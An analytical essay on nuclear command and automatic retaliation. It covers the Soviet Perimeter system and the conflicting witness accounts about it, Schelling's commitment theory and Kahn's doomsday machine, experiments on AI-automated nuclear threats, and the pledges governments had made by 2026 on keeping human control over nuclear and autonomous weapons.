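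David Hoffman, who wrote a book on the system called *The Dead Hand*, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders began to fear a decapitation strike in the late 1970s, as this dispute over missiles in Europe was growing. The Pershing missiles may explain the urgency but not the original idea, since Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on defence industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, dated the first design work to the mid-1960s.

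### From activation to launch

The best description of the procedure comes from Podvig, who relies heavily on a 2003 book by Valery Yarynich, a retired Soviet colonel who had worked on nuclear command systems. In outline, it worked like this:

1. In peacetime the missile forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order. If the early-warning system reported an attack, the duty officer at the General Staff would set up a conference call with the country's leaders. It probably had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
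2. If they agreed, they would send a "preliminary command" from portable terminals. This opened the channels for a launch order without launching anything. It also authorised a reserve command post to order a launch later, under certain conditions.
3. The General Staff would then wait for proof, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Leaders who were still alive would decide whether to retaliate, and could choose not to.
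4. If the reserve post confirmed the explosions and had also lost both the leadership and the General Staff's central command post, it could give the order itself.
5. Command rockets would take off carrying radio transmitters and send the launch order directly to individual silos, bypassing every headquarters in between.

The general secretary, unlike the American president, almost certainly could not order a nuclear attack alone. The Soviet officers at the reserve post would receive their authority only when the leaders sent the preliminary command, whereas Eisenhower's predelegation gave his commanders standing permission.

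The designers expected the command rockets to fly during a nuclear war. General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, said the command rockets' silos could withstand more than twice the pressure that ordinary missile silos were built for. Kataev said each rocket served a particular group of missiles and stood near the group but not within it.

*The Dead Hand* (Smith, 2009) describes a test of the relay on 13 November 1984. A missile took off from Kapustin Yar in southern Russia, and about forty minutes later an intercontinental missile left its silo in Kazakhstan. Western satellites detected the launch, but nobody attached much importance to it. The test is good evidence that a command rocket could set off other missiles, but it doesn't show who, or what, would launch the command rocket.

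Hoffman is confident that duty officers in a bunker would have made that decision. Podvig agrees that a person had to assess the situation, but says it is unknown how much freedom the officers had. They might have followed a checklist or used their own judgement. Their freedom matters because the command rockets removed most of the other people who could have delayed or refused the order.

### Four witnesses and an automatic trigger

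The proposed automatic trigger would have launched the command rockets without the officers' involvement. Kataev said that a leader who expected to die could "unblock" it in a crisis. The rockets would then launch if sensors detected the light, ground shock, radiation or change in air density caused by a nuclear attack.

Much of what outsiders know about this trigger comes from interviews that BDM, an American defence contractor, conducted for the Pentagon as the Cold War ended. *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995) collects the records. Four interviewees discussed the trigger in some detail, and they disagreed about it.

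| Witness | Former position | Account of the automatic trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, December 1992 | Deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces, responsible for control systems | It exists, but is switched off except in a crisis |
| Danilevich, December 1992 | Adviser on doctrine to the chief of the General Staff | The idea was very dangerous, so it was rejected and never developed |
| Kataev, June 1993 | Central Committee adviser on defence industry | It exists, and leaders would unblock it in a crisis |
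| Viktor Surikov, September 1993 | Deputy director of the main missile research institute | His team designed it and won approval, but the military rejected it |

Korobushin and Kataev are not really independent witnesses, because Korobushin gave his interview in Kataev's office and Kataev joined in. According to the record kept by Hines and colleagues, Korobushin first mentioned the trigger while arguing that an American targeting directive, PD-59, "would have been futile". Published accounts had suggested that the directive put Soviet leaders and command centres among the early targets, so he had a reason to make retaliation sound inevitable. When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set the system off, Korobushin answered that the system was not switched on.

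Danilevich seems to contradict himself. He first told Hines that a missile would take off after seismic readings showed a massive hit, and would signal the "automatic use" of the remaining weapons. A few minutes later he said that such automation could cause an accidental nuclear war, and that nobody had developed it in practice. He may first have been describing Perimeter, which had an automatic relay to the silos but did not make the decision automatically. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, quote him as calling automatic systems "too dangerous and unreliable", though that wording is Hines's paraphrase, and a fair one.

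Surikov is the most persuasive of the four on whether the trigger entered service, because he designed it and had little reason to invent its failure. He said he briefed his director, Iurii Mozzhorin, and Oleg Baklanov, the Central Committee secretary for military industry, and that both accepted the design. According to Surikov, Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice, and the trigger "was never realized".

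This is hard to reconcile with Korobushin's statement to Hines nine months earlier that the system was in place. One of them may have been mistaken or untruthful. Or Korobushin may have opposed the full design and later described Perimeter as more automatic than it was.

Podvig cites Soviet documents, which are better evidence than anyone's memory. They show that in the 1980s officials discussed an automatic mode, to be switched on in a "threatening period", but that the idea lacked support in the leadership and the system never operated that way. Hoffman also reports that the Soviets considered full automation and dropped it. But Burr and Savranskaya note that the historian Steven Zaloga and Bruce Blair, a former American missile launch officer who became a leading expert on nuclear command, both wrote that Perimeter went into service with an automatic trigger.

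The command rockets almost certainly existed, since all the witnesses accept them and the 1984 test fits. A design for an automatic trigger almost certainly existed too. The trigger probably never became operational, though this is not proven, and Perimeter probably kept people in the decision. The documents support both conclusions. The account of who approved the trigger and who stopped it is much less certain, because it depends on Surikov alone, as recorded in one interviewer's notes.

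### The party official and the generals

If Surikov is right, a political official was willing to hand the decision to sensors, but soldiers refused. That would reverse the pattern in Korea, Cuba and Vietnam, where civilians held the military back.

Baklanov's job may explain his position, since he oversaw the industry that would have built the trigger. Burr and Savranskaya report that several former officials complained that Soviet industry pushed unwanted weapons on the armed forces. Although Baklanov was a civilian, he did not have a head of government's responsibility for a war. Akhromeev and Korobushin knew how control systems fail, and their own men would have lived beside this one.

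Surikov did not say whether the general secretary heard of the proposal. Soviet leaders were not always closely involved in such matters. Danilevich said that Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, never took part in an exercise at the command centre, although Khrushchev and Brezhnev had. Podvig's documents mention a lack of support in "the leadership", which could mean politicians, generals or both. The country may therefore have avoided an automatic trigger without its top civilians ever having to decide against one.

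One engineer's story is a reason not to assume that the civilian will always be the cautious one, but it is too little evidence to conclude that officers are generally warier of automation than politicians.

### A reason to wait

Yarynich defended Perimeter as a safeguard against starting a war by mistake. Early-warning systems raise false alarms, and Danilevich mentioned flocks of geese as one cause. On 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites signalled that the United States had launched several missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, recognised the alarm as false.

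A leader who receives such a report has very little time. In PBS's *Russian Roulette*, Blair described a ten-minute deadline in Russian command posts for detecting an attack, assessing it and deciding whether to retaliate. A leader who expects to die in the attack may feel he must launch at once or lose the chance. As Yarynich explained to the journalist Nicholas Thompson (2009), he could instead switch on Perimeter and wait. If geese had set off the warning, Perimeter would stand down, and if the attack was real, somebody would still retaliate. Explosions on Soviet soil are also much easier to confirm than launches on the other side of the world.

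Switching Perimeter on demanded less of a leader than ordering an attack. Danilevich remembered a 1972 exercise in which officers asked Leonid Brezhnev to press a button to launch a retaliatory strike. Brezhnev trembled and asked his defence minister whether this was definitely an exercise. A leader in that state might be more willing to switch on Perimeter, because this was a preliminary command that he could still take back.

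How far this would have restrained Soviet leaders depends on what they planned to do after a warning, and the evidence on that conflicts. Podvig argues that they expected to wait for explosions, partly because their radars could not detect missiles early enough to make launching sooner safe. Korobushin said his main objective had been a system that could launch as soon as it detected an attack. By his account, an order took 13 seconds to travel from Moscow to every launch site, so the leaders could deliberate for more than ten minutes and still fire before the first warhead landed. Perhaps the forces prepared for both, and the leaders would have chosen when a warning came.

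Waiting also made sense only if enough missiles would survive. Perimeter could protect the order to launch but not the missiles. Surikov said truly knowledgeable Soviet leaders did not believe their forces could ride out an attack and respond effectively. Danilevich, however, said planners thought a tenth of the arsenal would be enough to inflict unacceptable damage. One document Podvig cites assumed that only about 15 per cent of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States.

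Switching the system on was itself dangerous because it removed the physical block that made a launch impossible in peacetime. If a single American missile fired by accident had then hit Moscow, it could have met both of the reserve post's conditions by causing a nuclear explosion and silencing the leadership and the General Staff. Podvig notes that Soviet leaders might have treated one explosion as an accident and held their fire. With the leaders dead, only the officers in the reserve post could have made that judgement. An automatic trigger would have been limited to what its designers had anticipated.

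### A deterrent that nobody announced

Perimeter could calm Soviet leaders because they knew about it, but it could not deter American leaders who were unaware of it. Because Moscow kept the system secret, an American president could have wrongly believed that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation. Hoffman calls this secrecy a dangerous mistake. The objection applies even more strongly to the doomsday machine of fiction and strategic theory, whose only purpose is to frighten the other side.

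Some Soviet officials understood the problem. According to documents Podvig cites, the proposal for an automatic mode included notifying the adversary when it was switched on. The leadership dropped the automatic mode and did not keep the plan to notify the Americans for the version that relied on people.

Podvig doubts that announcing Perimeter would have worked. The United States was sceptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first, and it might have dismissed a description of Perimeter as propaganda too. That doubt is reasonable for a statement alone, but a visible test of the command rockets, with an explanation, would have been harder to ignore. Moscow carried out such a test in 1984 but did not explain it.

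### The American rockets

The United States had its own command rockets, and Danilevich said it had them first. The Emergency Rocket Communications System put a radio package on a Minuteman missile so that Strategic Air Command could still send orders if a nuclear attack cut its normal links. Hines pointed out that a person had to push a button to launch the American rocket, and Danilevich agreed.

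The American rockets could carry an order across a wrecked country, but somebody with authority had to be alive to give it. To provide that authority, the United States relied on presidential succession and, in Eisenhower's time, on predelegation. Perimeter covered both authority and communications, since the preliminary command authorized the reserve post to give the order and the rockets let it send the order.

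Each side suspected the other of going further. Korobushin believed that American airborne command posts could activate a launch with a recording of the president's voice. He said the Soviet Union had developed "a similar but better system" in 1977. That date is earlier than the 1984 test and fits Kataev's memory that the command rockets were operational by the early 1980s at the latest. No document establishes when they entered service.

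### Perimeter today

Russia appears to have kept Perimeter. In 2011 General Sergei Karakayev, the commander of its rocket forces, told a Russian newspaper that the system was "on combat duty", according to The Blaze's *Unintended consequences*. That would mean crews keep it ready, not that anyone has activated it. Podvig had already told Thompson that it was "just another cog in the machine", one of several channels for sending a launch order.

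In 2025 Podvig thought that the basic procedures had probably changed little, because the geography and other considerations behind them were the same. Russia's published doctrine suggests otherwise. Since 2020 it has allowed nuclear use on reliable data that ballistic missiles are on their way to Russia or its allies, and in 2024 the government extended this to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig cautions that such statements may be meant mainly to keep an attacker uncertain. If Russian leaders do intend to fire on warning of an attack, Perimeter is a much weaker reason for them to wait.

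The system returned to the news on 31 July 2025, when President Donald Trump and Dmitry Medvedev, a former Russian president and now deputy chairman of its Security Council, traded insults on social media. Trump called the economies of Russia and India "dead" and told Medvedev to watch his words. Medvedev replied that Trump should remember "how dangerous the fabled 'Dead Hand' can be", as translated by the German broadcaster DW. He added that it supposedly does not exist, according to Militarnyi's *Response to Russia’s Nuclear Blackmail*.

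The next day Trump announced that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to "the appropriate regions", in case Medvedev's statements were more than words. NDTV's *After Dead Hand Threat, Donald Trump Moves Two Nuclear Submarines Near Russia* quotes him as saying that words "can often lead to unintended consequences". He did not specify which of Medvedev's remarks had provoked him, or whether the submarines were nuclear-armed or only nuclear-powered. The Moscow Times' *Trump Deploys Nuclear Submarines in Row With Russia* (2025) notes that the United States keeps nuclear-armed submarines on patrol at all times, so the order may have changed little at sea.

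Medvedev had used Perimeter as a threat, which Soviet leaders never did in public. He described the frightening automatic version of the system rather than the one the evidence supports. Although Medvedev does not command Russia's nuclear forces, Trump answered him with a military order. Charter 97 (2025) reported that Medvedev then stopped posting on Telegram and X.

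## Giving up control on purpose to make a threat believable

In Korea, Cuba, Vietnam and Kargil, political leaders tried to keep control of the decision to widen a war. The American economist Thomas Schelling argued that a leader may sometimes do better by giving up that control. If carrying out a threat would ruin the country that made it, an opponent has good reason to expect that country's leader to back down. An opponent who can see that the leader has lost the power to back down no longer has that reason to doubt the threat.

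*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), a lecture from 1959, explains why threats are hard to believe. Punishing the victim usually harms the threatener too, so he has to convince the victim that he would do it anyway.

Schelling (1960), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, used the sale of a house to show one way to make a threat believable. A buyer would pay up to $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. If he just refuses to go higher, a seller who knows what the house is worth to him will not believe him. So the buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, so the seller must accept $16,000 or lose the sale. The buyer has gained by making one of his own options worse. Schelling described such tactics, known as commitment devices, as a "voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of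 freedom of choice".

An army that burns the bridge behind it gives up the option to retreat, which makes its threat to fight believable. The enemy must then decide whether to attack soldiers who have to fight. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book *Arms and Influence*, Schelling compared this to the legal doctrine of "last clear chance", which blames an accident on the person who had the last chance to avoid it. In a crisis, each side wants the other to have that last chance.

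Some civilian leaders have ordered their military in advance to disobey any later order to stop resisting an invasion. In April 1940 the Swiss government told every soldier that if the country was attacked, any order to stop fighting was enemy propaganda. A Norwegian directive of 1949 told officers to mobilise after an attack without waiting for the government, and to treat orders to stop as false. Schelling thought both were mainly for discipline and morale, but they could also discourage an invader who hoped to frighten the cabinet into surrendering.

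Delegating nuclear authority to commanders can also make a threat more believable. Schelling noted that proposals to do so, an issue in the 1964 American presidential campaign, aimed partly to replace civilian hesitancy with military boldness, or at least to make the enemy think this had happened. A commander like MacArthur, whom the Joint Chiefs did not trust to wait, would have helped make such a threat believable.

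### Kahn's doomsday machine

Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at RAND, imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation. *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014), an excerpt from his 1960 book *On Thermonuclear War*, describes a device that would cost $10 billion and could destroy all human life. It would lie thousands of feet underground, connected to a computer and hundreds of sensors. If, say, five nuclear bombs exploded over the United States, the computer would set it off.

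A second version of the doomsday machine would enforce a code of conduct. The United States would publish a list of everything the Soviet Union must not do, and the computer would blow up the world if it detected a violation. Kahn pointed out that the Soviet Union would hurry to build its own machine and publish its own list. Each list would probably begin by forbidding the other side to have such a machine.

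Kahn did not want anyone to build a doomsday machine. According to the Hudson Institute, the research centre he later founded, he thought a deterrent should be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, not prone to accidents and controllable. The machine does very well on the first four, but a coding error could end the world, and nobody could intervene if deterrence failed. Giving leaders a switch did not satisfy him either, because he doubted that any country would pay billions to give a few people the power to kill everyone. He also thought an opponent might see building the machine as more provocative than an attack.

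Kahn was surprised that everyone he asked agreed with him. He had worried that some colonel would draw up a formal requirement for the device. He believed that most decision-makers would rather accept a large risk of surprise attack, or even surrender, than buy one.

### Threats that leave something to chance

Schelling proposed threatening a risk of war rather than the certainty of it. He called this "the threat that leaves something to chance".

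Suppose that a disputed territory is worth 5 to each side and that war would cost each side 100. An opponent who yields gets 0. One who holds out gains 5 if there is no war and loses 100 if there is. If *p* is the chance of war, holding out is worth on average:

5 × (1 − *p*) − 100 × *p* = 5 − 105*p*

This falls below zero once *p* passes 5/105, or about 4.8 per cent. An opponent who cares only about these numbers will therefore give way above that risk.

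If a threat fails, a small risk of war is also less harmful than certain war. Schelling considered threats that may fail for reasons unrelated to their size, such as a lost message or an opponent who has already committed himself. Suppose the leader would certainly lose the territory if he made no threat. With the numbers above, a threat of certain war is worth making only if the chance that it fails is below 4.8 per cent. If he threatens only a 4.8 per cent risk of war, the threat can fail about half the time and still be worth making. Schelling admitted that treating failure as unrelated to the threat's size is a special assumption. In reality, some opponents who would defy a small risk would give way to a large one.

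The risk has to come from something the leader does not control. If he says that he may go to war, he is also saying that he may not, and the opponent will guess which he would prefer. Schelling imagined a "little black box" containing a roulette wheel. Once a day the wheel spins, with a small, known chance of starting a total war. The owner cannot stop it until the opponent complies, so the opponent gains nothing by waiting for the owner to lose his nerve.

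No government has built such a box, but Schelling thought that crises and limited wars worked similarly. Forces on alert may react to a false alarm, commanders may misunderstand each other, and tired leaders may make mistakes. He compared the brink of war to a curved slope that gets steeper towards the bottom. A person who steps onto it, roped to his adversary, may slip despite his best efforts and take both down. The straying U-2 and the hunt for Soviet submarines in October 1962 created this kind of danger, though neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev had chosen those particular risks to frighten the other.

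Schelling thought that even a limited war the West expected to lose might deter the Soviet Union, because it could grow into a larger one. This changes the purpose of civilian supervision. Kennedy and Johnson tried to keep the risk of a wider war as low as they could. A leader who follows Schelling tries to keep it high enough to worry the opponent but still tolerable, even though nobody can measure that risk.

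### The cost of a false alarm

A threat made believable by giving up control may be carried out before the opponent has time to comply. Schelling gave the example of a driver whose hitchhiker pulls a gun. The driver speeds up and says he will crash the car unless the man throws the gun out the window. The hitchhiker has no reason to believe him until the car is going dangerously fast, and by then they may crash anyway.

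In a second example, a leader without an automatic system faces a 40 per cent chance of losing the same territory during a crisis. The territory is worth 5, so his expected loss is 2. He could instead install a machine that always retaliates, but any launch would start a war in which he loses 100, whether the trigger was a real challenge or a false alarm. Even if he never lost the territory in any other way, the machine would reduce his expected loss only if the total chance of a launch stayed below 2 per cent, because 2 per cent of 100 is 2.

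Suppose the machine cuts the chance of a challenge from 40 per cent to 1 per cent. If it also has a 1.5 per cent chance of launching by mistake, the leader's expected loss is about 2.5, and he would have been better off without the machine. The risk of a false launch also accumulates over time. At 0.5 per cent a month, it would reach the full 2 per cent in a little over four months, even if nobody ever made a challenge.

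The numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on what is at stake. If losing would be nearly as bad as war, a leader could accept a far higher chance of launch. Automatic retaliation is therefore easier to defend as a response to a nuclear attack than as a way to hold a province.

### Soldiers in Berlin and bombers over the Arctic

A device can strengthen a threat only if the adversary knows about it, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. The plot of Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) depends on the same mistake. As Ellsberg recalled in a book extract published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW, the film's Soviet leader installs a doomsday machine before telling anyone about it, and a bomber sent by a rogue American commander sets it off.

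The device must also be irreversible, at least until the opponent complies, or the opponent will wait for the leader to switch it off. It must be reliable too, which raises the always/never dilemma again, but with no officer to catch a mistake.

Governments have most often tried to meet these conditions by stationing soldiers in the place they want to protect. During the Cold War the Western allies kept about 12,000 troops in West Berlin, some 7,000 of them American, surrounded by a much larger Soviet army. The allied force, an example of what strategists call a tripwire, could not have held the city. "Bluntly, they can die," Schelling wrote of the troops, and he argued that their deaths would make it impossible for the United States to stay out.

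The garrison was visible and could not retreat once the fighting began. It was also much safer than a machine, because only an attack could set it off, not a false radar reading. But the president would still have had to choose how to respond, and the soldiers' deaths would only have made doing nothing very damaging. Presidents have sometimes accepted such damage. After the Beirut truck bombing of 1983, Reagan pulled the remaining marines out of the city within about four months. They were peacekeepers rather than a tripwire against an invasion, but the case shows that soldiers' deaths do not always commit a government to fight.

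Berlin also showed that an opponent will look for gaps in a commitment. The Western powers had committed themselves clearly to the western sectors but only vaguely to the city as a whole. When the Berlin Wall went up in 1961, they chose to interpret their obligations as not requiring force. Schelling thought the Soviet Union had probably expected this. The Soviet army never attacked West Berlin, which fits his theory, but nobody can tell how much that was due to the garrison and how much to the rest of America's forces.

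An ally can also commit a leader against his wishes. Chiang Kai-shek moved many of his best troops to Quemoy, a small island just off the Chinese coast, where evacuating them under fire would have been very difficult. This committed the United States, as well as Chiang, to defending the island, although Schelling thought that Washington might have preferred no such commitment.

President Nixon's secret nuclear alert of October 1969 met the conditions much less well. Nixon wanted the Soviet Union to press North Vietnam into a settlement, and hoped Moscow would believe he might do something extreme if it did not. Scott Sagan and Jeremi Suri reconstructed the episode in *The Madman Nuclear Alert* (2003). On 10 October General Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, ordered commanders around the world to raise their readiness, without telling them the real purpose. Strategic Air Command stopped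 its training flights and put more bombers on alert. On 27 October it began sending nuclear-armed B-52s on long patrols over the Arctic, towards the Soviet Union and back. The alert ended at the end of the month.

Nixon wanted Soviet intelligence to notice the alert but the American public to know nothing about it. Keeping it from the public spared him a political row at home, but it also meant that he had not staked his reputation on following through. Soviet leaders had to work out what the activity meant while they were also close to war with China. The alert was also easy to reverse, and Nixon reversed it without getting the help he wanted over Vietnam.

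Nixon pretended to be out of control but kept the decision to attack for himself. He did give up some of his protection against accidents, because armed bombers were flying near the Soviet Union under commanders who did not know why. He therefore took on some of the danger of Schelling's method without the commitment that was supposed to make it work.

### Testing automated threats on the British

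No country has openly used an automatic launch system to coerce another, so the political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz ran experiments instead of studying past cases. They circulated the results in 2025 as *Out of the Loop* and published them in January 2026 as *Delegating Destruction*.

In one experiment, British participants imagined that Russia invades Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. President Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. In one version, Putin makes the final decision to launch. In the other, he announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning sensors detect NATO's attack, and British and American intelligence confirm that the system is on. Participants then estimated the chance that Russia would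 carry out the threat and said whether Britain should defy it.

The table shows how answers to the automated threat differed from answers to the ordinary one.

| Participants | Estimated chance that Russia would carry out the threat | Support for defying it | Estimated chance of an accidental launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | 12.3 points higher | Lower: 20 per cent strongly opposed defiance, against 10.9 per cent | About 13 points higher |
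| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | Higher | No significant difference | Higher |
| 117 members of Parliament, October 2024 | No significant difference: about 39 per cent for both | 9 points lower | No significant difference |

Schwartz and Horowitz may have exaggerated the effect in the first study by telling participants outright that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. They removed this line from the later studies. Members of the public still found the automated threat more believable, but they were no longer significantly less willing to defy it.

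The MPs' answers are harder to explain. Schelling argued that automation makes a threat work by making it more believable. The MPs did not find the automated threat more believable, yet they were less willing to defy it. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was involved, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. Or they may have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would give them a better excuse to offer voters for backing down. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. The study included only 117 MPs, each of whom saw both versions, so the nine-point difference needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

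Even in the first study, 42 to 47 per cent of the public supported defying Putin. The researchers attribute this to Britain's duty to defend a NATO ally and to suspicion that Russia was bluffing. People who feel bound by an alliance may refuse to back down even when the risk is far above the 4.8 per cent in the simple calculation.

The scenario also skips the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing the other side that the system is running. Participants read that intelligence agencies had confirmed that it was running, but a real government would probably have only Putin's word and some ambiguous evidence.

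Supporters of automatic retaliation usually present it as a defence. In 2019 Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin argued that the United States needed its own "dead hand" to deter a nuclear attack. Schwartz and Horowitz replied in War on the Rocks that an aggressor could use the same technology to protect a conquest. Their experiments give this some support, because the imaginary Putin in the scenario threatens nuclear war to keep what he has just seized. Schwartz and Horowitz stress that they are not recommending such systems to anyone.

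### Secret overrides and rival machines

A leader who installs an automatic system wants the opponent to think that retaliation is certain, but he has an obvious reason to keep a hidden way of stopping it in case the alarm is false. The opponent knows this and will doubt any claim that no override exists. Schelling saw the same weakness in the house buyer's bet, because the seller could find the third person and pay him a modest sum to cancel the bet.

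Leaders have claimed that their responses were more automatic than they were. In 1959 Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the United States sent tanks to Berlin, "Our rockets will fly automatically," and the other Soviet officials repeated the word "automatically." Schelling noted that Khrushchev may not have had any missiles able to reach Washington. In the speech announcing the quarantine of Cuba, Kennedy promised "a full retaliatory response upon the Soviet Union" if any nuclear missile was launched from the island against a country in the Americas. That promise made it harder for him to do less, but he could still decide whether to retaliate.

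If an opponent suspects that the machine has an override, the threat is weaker but may still work. In the first example, an opponent who is 90 per cent sure that the machine is a fake still faces a 10 per cent risk of war, twice the risk needed to make him yield. Schwartz and Horowitz similarly argue that a claim to have switched on such a system need only be somewhat believable. But an opponent can test the machine with a very small violation. If nothing happens, he learns that either there is an override or the sensors missed him, and both possibilities will encourage him to try something larger.

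Both sides may also commit themselves at the same time. Schelling described two people bargaining by post who each sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives. Neither can then give way, though both would have preferred a deal. If two nuclear powers did this with automatic systems, neither leader would have the last clear chance to stop. Kahn's rival machines, each designed to enforce a ban on the other, are an extreme case. Schelling thought that fear of such a deadlock might discourage people from committing themselves, but this helps only if both sides recognise the danger in time.

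Giving up control on purpose also depends on the opposing leader still controlling his own forces. A threat cannot restrain a leader whose generals have started an operation without him, as may have happened to Nawaz Sharif before Kargil. Partly for this reason, Schelling preferred threatening a risk of war to threatening certain war. If the opponent cannot stop his own forces, both countries may still avoid war because the threat created only a risk of it.

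Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, accepts that an automatic launch system could make a threat clearer and more believable, but concludes that the risks outweigh any advantage in bargaining. Somebody could feed the system false data or fake an attack to set it off. Leaders also tend to overestimate their control over events, so they may underestimate the risk they are running. He also objects that the ethics of war requires a proper authority to make the decision to go to war, which does not happen if a machine launches without human intervention.

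On the other hand, Johnson suggests that leaders may find it easier to give way to an impersonal risk than to a rival's willpower. They can say they were being sensible in backing down from a dangerous process already under way, whereas yielding to a rival would lose them face. This fits the suggestion that MPs wanted an excuse they could give to voters.

Looking reckless may also harm a leader who makes such a threat. Schelling doubted that a government that has to appear responsible could keep up a reputation for being impetuous. Schwartz and Horowitz expected automated nuclear threats to make the British public more hostile to Russia and more supportive of military spending and nuclear weapons than ordinary nuclear threats would, but they found no significant difference. They explain that people already felt so threatened by the ordinary threat that the automated one could add little.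 They questioned only people on the receiving end of the threat. A leader's own citizens and allies might be less forgiving when they learn that he has let a computer decide whether to start a nuclear war.

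## What governments have reserved for humans and what they have handed to military AI

By December 2026 the United States, Britain, France and China had said that people must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The United States had made no such promise about conventional weapons. Its policy let a weapon choose and attack targets by itself once senior officials had approved that type. Its forces were also using AI to prepare intelligence and plans for real operations.

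Political leaders' control varies widely across these uses. Leaders still decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. With autonomous weapons, they or their appointees may set only the rules the weapons operate under. When software helps officers pick targets, the decision to buy it may have been the last real one that political leaders made.

### Promises about the nuclear launch

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France made a joint promise in a UN working paper that did not mention AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), an article by a retired American general, quotes the promise. The State Department put the same language into a draft declaration on military AI, but the published version did not mention nuclear weapons.

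President Joe Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, agreed on a shorter statement in Lima on 16 November 2024, published in the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser said the two countries had never made this statement before (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, White House, 2024). China's official summary of the meeting included the same point, Dawn reported.

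A month later Congress added a statement of policy to the annual defence act. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee went further and approved a ban, which the Arms Control Association describes in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The ban is part of the defence bill for 2027, which Congress was still considering in early December.

| Text | Operative words | What it leaves undefined |
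|---|---|---|
| US, British and French working paper, 2022 | "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use | Which actions are critical |
| Biden-Xi statement, November 2024 | "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | What counts as control, and whether it extends to the warnings and advice behind the decision |
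| US defence act for 2025 | AI should not compromise "the principle of requiring positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decision | How anyone would check |
| Senate committee's bill, June 2026 | No AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" | Whether AI may supply the warning or choose the targets |

The oldest text covers the most because it includes the actions that inform a decision, while the Biden-Xi statement covers only the decision itself. A president who ordered a launch because faulty software had reported an attack would still have complied with that statement. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate ban on using AI to pick nuclear targets, but the committee left it out.

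None of these formulas requires the human to be a political leader, although in the United States only the president can order nuclear use. The Soviet Perimeter system would probably have satisfied the Biden-Xi formula because officers in a bunker would have given the order, but the automatic trigger that Soviet engineers designed would not have satisfied it.

American executive branch policy has become less explicit. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI*, which Biden issued in October 2024, came with a framework that barred agencies from using AI to remove the human from the president's nuclear decisions. On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which rescinded Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance", so the clearest written ban appears to have lapsed. The new memorandum does not mention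 nuclear weapons, but it orders a classified annex that may deal with them. The policy in the defence act still stands, and nothing suggests that Trump wants AI to launch missiles.

Russia does not appear to have made any comparable promise. In late 2025 it voted against a UN General Assembly resolution calling for human control over nuclear command systems that use AI. The United States also voted against it, despite having promised such control three years earlier, so the vote does not reliably show which governments accept the principle.

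### AI in nuclear warning and communications

Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its nuclear communications systems or its formal procedures for deciding on nuclear use. But he also quotes General Anthony Cotton, then the head of US Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", though AI would remain subordinate to human authority. The two statements are consistent only if Cotton meant the staff work around a decision rather than the formal procedure, and he did not say how to distinguish them.

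The boundary is hard to draw in practice. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 systems for nuclear command and communications, and many ordinary sensors and networks feed into them. A program that analyses images for a conventional war may also influence what a president believes in a nuclear crisis. Shanahan warns that neither the president nor his advisers may know that AI produced some of their information. People under stress and short of time also tend to trust machines too much, which specialists call automation bias.

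AI could also improve warning systems, which might then track missiles more consistently and raise fewer false alarms, giving a leader more reason to wait. Shanahan accepts this but thinks the risks outweigh the benefits if AI shortens the time for a decision or reduces the number of people involved. He wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI, the kind that writes text, in assessments that support nuclear options.

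### Approving the weapon and setting its rules

The main American rules for conventional weapons are in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an ...". The directive does not ban such weapons, but it requires a design that lets commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

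Three senior U.S. defense officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it before the military fields it. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff are among the three both times. The third is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first stage and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. The two under secretaries at each stage are civilians whom the president appoints with the Senate's consent. Neither the president nor the secretary of defense has to approve the weapon.

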